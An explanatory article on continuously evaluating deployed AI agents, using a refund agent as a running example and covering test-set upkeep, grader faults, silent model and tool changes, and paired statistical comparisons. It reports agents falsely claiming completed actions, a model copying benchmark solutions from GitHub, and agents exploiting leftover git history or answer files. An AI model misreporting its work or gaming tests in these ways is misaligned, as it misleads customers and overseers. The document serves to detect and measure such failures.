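# Continuous evaluation of deployed AI agents

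## What a deployed agent is and how it can be measured

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Once a company connects it to an order database, a payment system and an email account, the model can look up a purchase, issue a refund and write to the customer, choosing each step based on the last. Companies use these agents in customer service, programming, banking and many other fields.

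A test before release measures the agent as it is that day. Afterwards the model, its instructions, its tools, the company's rules and the people who write to it all change, sometimes without the team noticing, so the old result describes the agent less and less accurately. Continuous evaluation means measuring an agent for as long as it is in service. It relies on four instruments: a stored set of test tasks, review of sampled live work, a scorecard for each version of the agent, and an ongoing comparison of the agent's stated confidence with actual outcomes.

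### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop's support agent handles refund requests in 10,000 live runs a week, where a live run is one piece of work the agent does for a real user. In one run, a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes the model this message, the shop's standing instructions (the prompt) and a list of available tools. The model requests one of the tools, such as the order lookup. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model writes a closing message. The model and the harness both affect what the customer gets, so Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the two together.

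The same guide defines most of the vocabulary of testing. A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. Here, the inputs are the complaint about the lamp and an order record that confirms the purchase, and the success criterion is that the customer gets $60 back. A trial is one attempt at a task. Teams run several trials per task because the same model can act differently on the same input. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards, such as whether the payment system has recorded a $60 refund.

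A grader is a program, a person, or a second language model acting as an AI judge that scores the run. A run can have several graders. In Anthropic's refund example, programs check that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. An AI judge then checks the conversation for empathy and a clear explanation.

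### When the transcript and the outcome disagree

An agent can end a conversation by saying it has paid a refund when it has not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and measures how common it is in 9,876 published runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and a program compares the final database with the required one. The agents, built on eight families of models, failed 1,730 times. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action. One agent reported a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

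In telecom the share was 3%. The simulated customer there could check the state independently, which may explain the difference, but only one domain worked this way, so Advani leaves the cause open. The share also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures to 79%. If 4% of the shop's weekly runs failed and the airline rate held, 180 customers a week would receive a false confirmation.

Later work also found agents reporting success on tasks they had failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks deliberately altered to be harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in nearly every altered run, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order's status. Because the tasks were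 designed to make agents fail, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined failures that users reported from ordinary use and found that 10.3% involved an agent misreporting its own actions. That figure is a share of complaints, and it leaves out customers who believe a false confirmation and so have no reason to complain yet.

Checking only the outcome can miss violations along the way. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, points out that a final snapshot of the database cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information or reached the right result by a prohibited route. The refund agent could pay the correct sum to the correct customer after reading out somebody else's address. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27–78% of runs that a related benchmark had counted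 as successes. A team therefore needs a record of the outcome and a record of what the agent said and did, and needs to know which one a given score is based on.

### What changes after release

A crashed server raises an alarm. The changes below can all lower the quality of the refund agent's work while every log stays clean.

The model itself can change while its name stays the same. Developers often request a model by an alias, a general name that the provider assigns to whichever version it currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all of them offer dated version identifiers, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each alias currently refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek served several successive versions under the name deepseek-chat. Requesting a dated version helps, but no provider in the sample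 gave outsiders a way to verify that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. After a version change, the shop's agent might start to treat "I want to send this back" as a request for an exchange, and every tool call would still succeed.

Harnesses and prompts change faster, and the developers usually make these changes themselves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent, on the same 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases did not solve a significantly larger share of the tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. Every concrete regression (a loss of performance after a change) that the paper documented had passed the project's automated checks.

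A case from spring 2026 shows how hard it is for a company to spot such losses from inside. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Anthropic's programming agent to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour, and added a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Code review, several layers of tests and internal use all missed the bug. Weeks of testing also showed no harm from the prompt instruction, until a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop. Users exposed the problem, though their complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback because each change affected different users at different times.

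A tool can change how it interprets requests without returning an error. Suppose the payment service starts reading amounts in cents instead of dollars. The agent requests a refund of 60, the service accepts the request, and the customer receives 60 cents. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services with changes of this sort. One change renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted the old name but ignored it and stored an event with no participants. Given complete documentation, agents new to the service succeeded in 88–100% of tasks. Agents that had already used the older version succeeded in only 26–49%, because they copied their earlier call, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user that the task was done. Agents that keep notes or past conversations are therefore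 especially vulnerable to tool changes that produce no error.

An agent can also lag behind company policy. If the shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30 but the old page stays in the document store, the agent will keep approving refunds that the new rule forbids. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a real case in a regulated financial deployment. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept retrieving the earlier version of the policy and imposing the check. Internal audit found the error, which operational monitoring had missed.

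Correcting the documents is not enough either. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents on 668 tickets, most of them from simulated companies whose policies change over six stages while outdated drafts remain searchable. A program checked each result in the ticketing system. Most failures occurred while the agent was handling a ticket, even when it already had the rule it needed.

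Finally, the customers change. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of domestic refunds and 70% of cross-border ones. If cross-border requests grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall success rate falls from 92.5% to 87.5%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of chatbot logs, found clear trends across the user population but comparatively little change in individuals, which suggests that shifts in who is writing matter more than shifts in how any one person writes. It is less certain how much such shifts lower the quality of a model's answers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies this question with 81 models and describes robust measurement of the effect as an open challenge.

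### Four instruments

Offline evaluation runs the agent on stored tasks without real users, typically in a copy of the shop's systems. The team sets the success criteria in advance and can repeat the test before a change reaches anybody. Live evaluation examines work the agent has done for real customers. It shows what customers ask, but their requests have no predefined correct answers, and any failure a reviewer finds has already reached a customer.

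The offline evaluation set might hold 150 refund tasks involving damaged goods, late returns, or customers who ask for more than the order cost. The team runs one version of the agent several times on each task and calculates pass rates per task and overall. Because the tasks stay the same, a clear drop in pass rates after a change suggests a regression. But the set covers only situations that someone thought to include, and Anthropic warns that a set that doesn't match real use can create false confidence.

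Spot review starts with a sample of the week's live runs. Reviewers read each transcript, look up the outcome in the payment records and note what went wrong. This gives them an estimate of the failure rate and a list of causes, including ones nobody had foreseen. But spot review can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects 10 of the week's 10,000 runs and the shop reviews 200 at random, there is about an 82% chance that the sample will include none of the affected runs.

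A scorecard is a dated record of separate measurements for one version of one agent. For the refund agent, it could list the offline pass rate, the estimated live failure rate, the number of refunds paid against policy, the cost per run and the share of cases handed to staff. Listing these separately lets a manager see when a new version is cheaper and faster but pays more refunds that it should have refused. A scorecard only compiles existing measurements, so it has the same gaps they do, and it may describe a version the shop has since replaced.

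The fourth instrument measures calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. On each run, the agent estimates the probability that it handled the refund correctly. The team stores this estimate and later compares it with the outcome. If the agent is well calibrated, 80% of the runs it rates at 80% succeed. A team that knows how far to trust these estimates can send doubtful cases to a person, but good calibration alone doesn't identify those cases. An agent that states 90% on every run and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet the team can't use its estimates to tell which thousand runs failed this week. Measuring calibration also requires true outcomes. If the team treats the agent's closing message as the outcome, it is only comparing two claims by the same agent.

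### How teams measure agents in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, gives the most detailed picture. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 whose systems had reached either stage.

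Their best-known finding, that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation, comes from a question that only 31 people answered. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figure means that about 23 of them use human checking, whether or not they rely on it most. AI judges were at 52% and rule-based checks at 42%. The interviews still support the general picture, since 15 of the 20 teams had no curated set of test tasks and worked from user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Some had good reasons for this. Building a test set in a regulated field could take months of expert labelling, and the mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance came to light only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

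Two of the interviewed teams combined an AI judge with expert review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and the teams also sampled some of the high-confidence ones at random. Pan and colleagues caution that their sample probably overrepresents their own professional networks, and they offer the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed rates.

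Newer surveys, though smaller or less neutral, find that systematic testing is far from universal. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, of 27 AI product companies tied to one startup accelerator. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and three had structured test sets with automated pipelines. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 52.4% of organisations reported offline evaluations and 37.3% reported live ones.

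The most recent figures, from August 2026, come from a survey of 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, reported in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026). Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other language-model feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Asked which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 26% chose tools for observing live systems, while automated evaluation came third at 21%. The gap between the top two is too small to be statistically meaningful.

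## Building and maintaining an offline evaluation set

Anthropic recommends that a team without a test set start with 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough to detect with that few. The tasks should come from past failures and from the checks developers make by hand before a release. For the refund agent, that means the bug tracker, the support queue and the few conversations the team always tries before shipping a new prompt. If there isn't time to add every candidate, the failures that hurt customers most should come first.

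### From a complaint to a test task

Suppose a customer complains, "One of my two lamps came broken. Your assistant said it had refunded my card, but the money went to a card I cancelled last year." Staff look up the run and find that the customer used a card ending in 4417 to buy two $60 lamps, but the customer's profile still listed an older card, ending in 0932, as the default. The customer had asked for the money back "on my card", and the agent refunded $60 to the older card.

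Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a run. They might disagree about a refund if the task doesn't make clear which card to use. One could hold that a refund always goes to the card used for the purchase, the other that the agent should have asked which card the customer meant. *SABER* (2025), which re-audited a customer-service benchmark, found the same ambiguity in some of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the instruction was to "pay with the credit card" but the customer had several on file.

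When a task has more than one defensible answer, the cause is often an ambiguous policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the 50 airline tasks of tau2-bench and found seven on which the written policy supported more than one answer. Three models succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven and 51% on the rest, and their results on the seven also varied more from trial to trial. A later release of the benchmark fixed the tasks one at a time, which left two tasks that depend on the same clause with opposite answers. Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead, because one sentence then settles every task that depends on it. A shop, for example, could add the rule "Refunds go to the card that paid for the order" to the policy its agent reads. It could also make the payment tool reject any other card. In the benchmark's retail tasks, Cao found two ambiguities that did no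 harm because the tools blocked the disputed actions.

The team can now write success criteria. There must be exactly one new refund, of $60, to card 4417, and the second lamp must stay on the order as sold. The closing message must state the correct amount and card. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. The identity check is an exception because the shop's policy requires it before any payment.

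A grader must check only requirements that the agent can learn from its instructions, its policy or the conversation. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a database task whose grader required the agent to leave the database file byte-for-byte identical, although the instructions never mentioned this.

Next, the team adds a reference solution, a known correct run that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. The team should also test the graders on runs that should fail: a $120 refund, a refund to card 0932, a message announcing a refund that nobody paid, and a run in which the agent does nothing. These tests are needed because a grader can pass a wrong answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes an office task that required the agent to tell each manager the cost of some equipment and whether the budget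 covered it. The grader gave full marks to replies that stated the cost but got the budget answer backwards.

The set also needs cases in which the agent should not issue a refund. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included both questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. A second version of the lamp task might keep the same customer and message but include a record showing that the shop refunded the lamp last week.

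Such tasks are easy to pass by accident. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in tau2-bench whose correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. The twin task therefore also needs to check for actions the agent should take, such as telling the customer the date of the earlier refund and closing the ticket as a duplicate.

Finally, every trial starts from a clean environment: a fresh copy of the order database, a fixed date, and no files or notes from earlier trials. Without the fixed date, the lamp would eventually fall outside the return window. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of 50 airline tasks, partly because some of the others referred to dates that had already passed.

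Data left over from earlier trials can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to a code repository) from previous trials. The refund agent could benefit in the same way from a saved note about card 4417. But if the first trial's refund stays in the database, the second trial looks like a duplicate claim, and a correct refusal counts as a failure.

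The finished task might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | refund-017: one of two lamps broken, two cards on file |
| Source | Customer complaint, 10 March |
| Starting state | Two lamps at $60 each, delivered 7 March, paid with card 4417; default card 0932; date fixed at 10 March |
| Customer's message | "One of my lamps arrived broken. Please put the money back on my card." |
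| Required outcome | One new refund of $60 to card 4417; second lamp unchanged |
| Required conduct | Identity check before payment; closing message gives the correct amount and card |
| Policy clauses | Damaged goods; refunds to the paying card |
| Runs that must pass | Reference solution |
| Runs that must fail | No action; $120 refund; refund to 0932; false confirmation |
| Owner | Refunds team |
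| Version 1.0, 14 March | First version |
| Version 1.1, 2 April | Grader now accepts "60 dollars" as well as "$60"; team rescored stored runs |
| Version 2.0, 1 June | New policy requires a photo of damaged goods; team added one to the starting state and ran the agent again |

### Capability tasks and regression tasks

Capability tasks measure progress on things the agent still does badly, such as splitting a refund between a gift card and a credit card, so their pass rate starts low. Regression tasks check that the agent can still do what it already did reliably, so their pass rate should stay close to 100%. If a team averages the two groups, an improvement on capability tasks can hide a decline on regression tasks.

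When the agent has learned to split refunds, the task moves into the regression group. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for this move, but a few successes are too little evidence that the agent has learned the task, because an agent with an 80% success rate has about a one-in-three chance of passing five trials in a row.

Moving tasks also changes the averages. Suppose 50 capability tasks have an average pass rate of 60%, and the team moves out the ten that the agent always passes. The remaining 40 average 50%, although the agent is as good as before. The team should record the move as a new version of the set.

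### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark's hardest level and later 95%. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to both bug fixes and a less constrained harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's team, separates the two effects. Replacing the team's standard harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised the score to 78% with the grading unchanged. The team then marked eight tasks correct after checking them by hand and removed a ninth that needed a dataset no longer online, which brought the score to 95%.

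Some grading errors came from tiny differences, such as rejecting 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Nobody had noticed these errors because the best agents scored around 20% when the team built the benchmark, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The effect of the harness also depended on the model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the standard harness.

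The set also had errors in the other direction. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of strong agents and found that 15 of the 45 tasks had faulty questions, answers or grading, or were impossible to solve. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper, usually by reading the answer from an existing file. In one task, it could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting library's default colours.

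The repair removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten. On the corrected set, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with the standard harness and 90% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. This smaller gap is a good reason to measure a harness effect again after repairing an evaluation set, but it doesn't refute the earlier 36-point difference, because the tasks and some settings had changed.

### How a set goes bad

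Careful work before release doesn't prevent such faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review, AI-assisted auditing and attempts to cheat it. Buchanan and colleagues still had to repair 28 tasks within months. Of these, 57% had instructions that didn't match the grader, 43% were affected by changes outside the task, such as to a software package or a website, and 29% allowed too little memory, disk space or time (a task could have several faults). A company's own set usually gets less scrutiny, so its owners should expect a similar or larger share of faults.

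Rerunning every reference solution on a schedule catches much of the damage from outside changes. In Terminal-Bench, every fault of that kind broke the reference solution. An outdated policy is harder to catch. If the shop starts to require a photo of damaged goods but the test environment still holds the old policy, the reference solution will keep passing because the grader follows the old policy too. Xiao and Cai found a similar problem in a legal benchmark, where rerunning the code that had produced the answer key reproduced the key's errors. The lamp task lists its policy clauses so that when the shop changes one, the team can look up every task that depends on it.

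An agent can also pass a task because the answer has leaked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of 731 programming tasks taken from public repositories. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those again once the team blocked the site. The shop can cause a leak itself if an engineer fixes a failing task by pasting its conversation into the prompt as an example. The agent will then pass that task, but it may do no better with the next customer who has two cards. A team can guard against this by withholding some tasks from the people who write the prompt, much as the CORE-Bench team kept a second set of papers in reserve.

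The last problem is saturation, which happens when the agent passes nearly every solvable task and the set can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests didn't capture gains on longer work.

A benchmark can stop distinguishing between agents long before their scores reach 100%. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, studied SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark. In September 2024, the scores of its ten best agents spanned 19.2 percentage points. Two years later they spanned 3.6, with each agent solving 76–80% of the tasks. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions, while agents next to each other in the ranking typically differed by 0.2–0.4 points, so their order meant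 very little.

The usual remedy for saturation is harder tasks, but a saturated set is still useful as a regression test. Teams can also use it to compare agents on measures other than pass rate. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found two agents that both scored 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run. For the refund agent, the team could record the cost of each run and the number of messages the customer had to write.

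### Revising and retiring tasks

Revision starts with reading transcripts, first for tasks the agent never passes, because Anthropic finds that zero successes over many trials most often means a broken task. Suspiciously easy passes come next. Nadgir and colleagues compared each grade with what the agent had actually done, and their decisions carry over well to a company's set. The company repairs the task or the grader if the agent did the work correctly but failed. If the agent passed without doing the work, the company removes the task or closes the shortcut. It also removes tasks that nobody could solve. If the agent made a mistake, the company leaves the task unchanged, however much it lowers the score.

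Maintainers disagree about whether to change the graders. Dan and colleagues corrected instructions but never changed a test's requirements to match the instructions. They discarded 89 tasks, mostly because the tests or the grading setup were at fault. They argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues repaired both instructions and graders. For a refund agent, repairing both makes more sense, because the shop's policy determines what is correct and a grader that contradicts it is wrong. Dan and colleagues' check on repairs is worth copying with either approach. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, solved the revised task from its text alone, and they went ahead with the repair only if that solution passed.

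AI reviewers can help find suspect tasks, but people have to decide which ones to repair. Of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues' AI reviewers flagged, 57% were repaired, and the reviewers missed 29% of the tasks that needed repair. These figures overstate the reviewers' independent skill, since their reports helped determine which tasks were repaired. Human review takes time. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each.

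A task should leave the set when the shop no longer offers the service it tests, when a policy change makes it meaningless, or when repairing it would take more work than writing a new one. The team keeps the old version and records why the task was removed. Someone must be responsible for this work. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team run the infrastructure while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks. In *AlphaEval*'s survey, 70% of companies left testing to developers as a side task.

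### Keeping scores comparable

Every score should be reported with the version of the set used. When the set changes, the team runs the same agent once on both the old and new versions. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this with GPT-4 on a benchmark of office tasks. The model scored 49% on the 2024 version and 57% on the corrected one, so eight points of any later improvement over the old score could come from the corrections.

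Suppose the shop's current agent scored 84% on version 1 of the set last month and now scores 90% on version 2, while a proposed replacement scores 91% on version 2. The replacement is one point ahead, which may be noise. Comparing its score with last month's 84% would wrongly suggest a seven-point gain.

The six-point difference between versions can vary by agent, so the team can't simply subtract it from every future score. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. The ranking barely changed, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and the two weakest agents did worse on the repaired version. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) also found an uneven shift between two versions of a test that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It recommends comparing versions using systems from across the range of earlier scores.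 The shop could run its current agent, last year's agent and a cheaper model on both versions. If it cannot run any agent on both, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) advises treating the scores as two separate series.

A team can apply a corrected grader or answer key to stored runs without running the agent again. Xiao and Cai found that the grader for a set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. After they corrected this and a second fault, which made a tax bill of zero impossible to answer correctly, three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with the same responses. If the team changes anything the agent sees, including the policy, the customer's message or the order record, the agent has to try the task again. The lamp task's version numbers reflect this difference, since 1.1 changed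 only the grader and 2.0 changed the starting state.

Comparing two versions of the evaluation set takes few runs when few tasks change. If 20 of 150 tasks are revised and each task gets five trials, testing one agent on both versions of those 20 takes 200 runs, against 1,500 for running both sets in full. This works only if the other 130 tasks are unchanged. If the team has altered the test environment, it needs to run those again too.

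## Re-running the set after each change

A team re-runs its evaluation set to find out whether a change has helped or harmed the agent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends an automatic run after any change to the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents. For an agent, changes to the tools or the harness should also trigger a run. Because a provider can update a model without notice, the team should also run the set on a schedule.

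Edits that look harmless also need a run. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small models on three sets of 30 cases: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. For one model, Qwen 2.5, adding generic rules to the prompt cut passes on the citation cases from 26 to 9 but raised passes on the extraction cases from 4 to 22. A team that tested only extraction would have released the new prompt as a clear improvement.

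Other results in the study are harder to interpret. A fuller rewrite of the instructions lowered the other model, Llama 3, from 19 citation passes to 16, but each of the 30 cases was run only once, so the drop could easily be chance. In an earlier test with 20 extraction cases, an improved prompt lowered Llama 3 from 20 passes to 18, while in the larger test the rewrite raised it from 0 of 30 to 28. The starting scores, all passes in one test and none in the other, are too far apart to be chance, so the two tests probably differed in more than size. The results still support Commey's point that prompt edits need testing.

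### How far a score moves by chance

Suppose the shop's set has grown to 300 tasks and the refund agent passes 270 of them, or 90%. That score depends partly on luck. The team could have written 300 other, equally good tasks, and the agent might fail tomorrow on a task it passed today. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on that whole supply:

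standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. For the shop, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the shop's scores would mostly fall between roughly 87% and 93%.

If the team measures two versions separately and compares only the totals, both scores contribute error. The standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.7²), or 2.4 points, and 1.96 times that is 4.8. The two versions must therefore differ by about 5 points before the team can tell them apart, or by nearly 7 with 150 tasks.

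An agent's score varies between runs even when the tasks stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of programming agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run, which could be due to this variation alone.

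Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, is not a good way to remove this variation. At temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent under test. One configuration solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises leaving the setting alone unless the team wants to study the agent at the new temperature.

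The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the shop built its 300 tasks from 100 complaints, with three variants of each. If the variants of a complaint always pass or fail together, the set holds only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 3.0 points instead of 1.7. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. Repeated trials cause the same problem. If a team runs each task five times, the 1,500 results aren't independent, so the team should average the trials for each task and then calculate the standard error across the 300 averages.

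### Comparing two versions task by task

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the team can compare them task by task. Both tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so a lucky or unlucky choice of tasks has much less effect on the difference between their scores than on either score alone.

Suppose a new prompt raises the number of passes on a 300-task set from 270 to 278, a gain of 2.7 percentage points. Both versions pass 264 tasks and both fail 16. The new version passes 14 tasks that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed.

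The 280 tasks with unchanged verdicts don't favour either version, so the sign test uses only the other 20. If the new prompt made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to go either way. Twenty coin tosses split 14–6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time. This two-sided p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gain could be chance. A 15–5 split would have met the threshold, with a p-value of 4%.

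The paired standard error shows how much the team has gained. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a formula based on the share of tasks newly passed (a) and newly failed (b):

paired standard error = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

With a = 14/300 and b = 6/300, the standard error is 1.5 points. It would have been 2.3 points if the team had compared only the two totals. The 95% range for the true effect runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.6 points.

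That range is more useful than the p-value when the team mainly wants to avoid harm. The team can't yet say that the new prompt is better, but it has good evidence that the prompt doesn't lower performance by more than a point on tasks like these. Suppose instead that 10 tasks had improved and 10 had worsened. The measured difference would be zero, and the range would run from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.9. A team that tolerates a loss of at most 2 points could not approve this version on that evidence, although the test found no significant difference. The team has to set its tolerance before the run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes in advance the bounds within which a difference counts as none.

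The same paper also compares two samples from the same model, a check that a shop can copy. The shop would run its current version twice and count how many tasks get a different verdict the second time. If 18 do, then 20 changes under a new prompt are not unusual, and the six new failures may have nothing to do with the prompt. To find out, the team can run both versions several more times on the tasks that changed. Re-running only the new version's failures and counting the ones that now pass would favor the new version, because the old version's failures don't get a second chance.

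A low p-value can still mislead if something affected a whole run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test on two single runs applies only to those runs and can't show that the methods behind them differ. If the payment system's test copy was slow on Tuesday, when the team ran the new version, many tasks may have failed for a reason unrelated to the prompt. Running both versions during the same hours on the same machines removes much of this risk.

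### How many tasks and trials a team needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a change of a given size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

Here d is the smallest true change the team wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The constant 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d. In the shop's example, V is about 0.066. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 575 tasks, and a 2-point change about 1,300. The shop's 300 tasks are enough to detect a change of roughly 4 points.

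Few companies can write 1,300 good refund tasks, but most can run each task more than once. Repeated trials reduce the noise from the agent's own variation, though not from the choice of tasks. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the agent's variation is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons, so extra trials help a lot. Two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval must differ by 11 points to be told apart from separate totals. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many trials reduces it to between 2 and 4.

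Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each version must run their full set of 500 tasks to detect a gain. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a 5-point gain takes 2 runs, a 2-point gain takes 9 and a 1-point gain takes 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to comparisons on those 500 tasks. A team that wants to know which version will do better for future customers also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

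Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASPER* that an overall score is too coarse to show which kind of request got worse, while a single failed task is too little evidence of a regression. They recommend comparing groups of related tasks, such as all the cross-border refunds. Their system forms the groups automatically, runs a few tasks from each on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse, based on changes in the agent's behaviour. On programming tasks, it found the affected groups sooner than a random order did, though that is a weak baseline. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If none of 20 independent groups has changed, testing each at the 5% level still gives a 64% chance of flagging at least one. A flagged group is therefore a reason to run more trials on those tasks before blaming the change.

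The calculations are easy to automate. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does paired comparisons and related tasks using methods that are all decades old.

### pass@k and pass^k

When an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. The two are equal when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer among several is enough, such as a programming agent whose attempts can be tested automatically, and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time.

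Two agents with the same average pass rate can have different pass^5 and pass@5 scores. Suppose one refund agent has a 90% chance of passing each task. Its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and its pass@5 is almost 100%. Another agent always passes nine tasks in ten and never passes the rest, so its average, pass^5 and pass@5 are all 90%.

These agents need different repairs. The first fails unpredictably, so any customer may be affected, and a second attempt or a check before payment would help. The second fails on particular requests, perhaps every refund split between a gift card and a credit card. Retrying those requests is useless, but the team knows what to fix and can send them to staff in the meantime. The difference also affects comparisons between versions, because two runs of the first agent on 300 tasks would give different results on about 54 of them, while two runs of the second would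 give the same results on every task.

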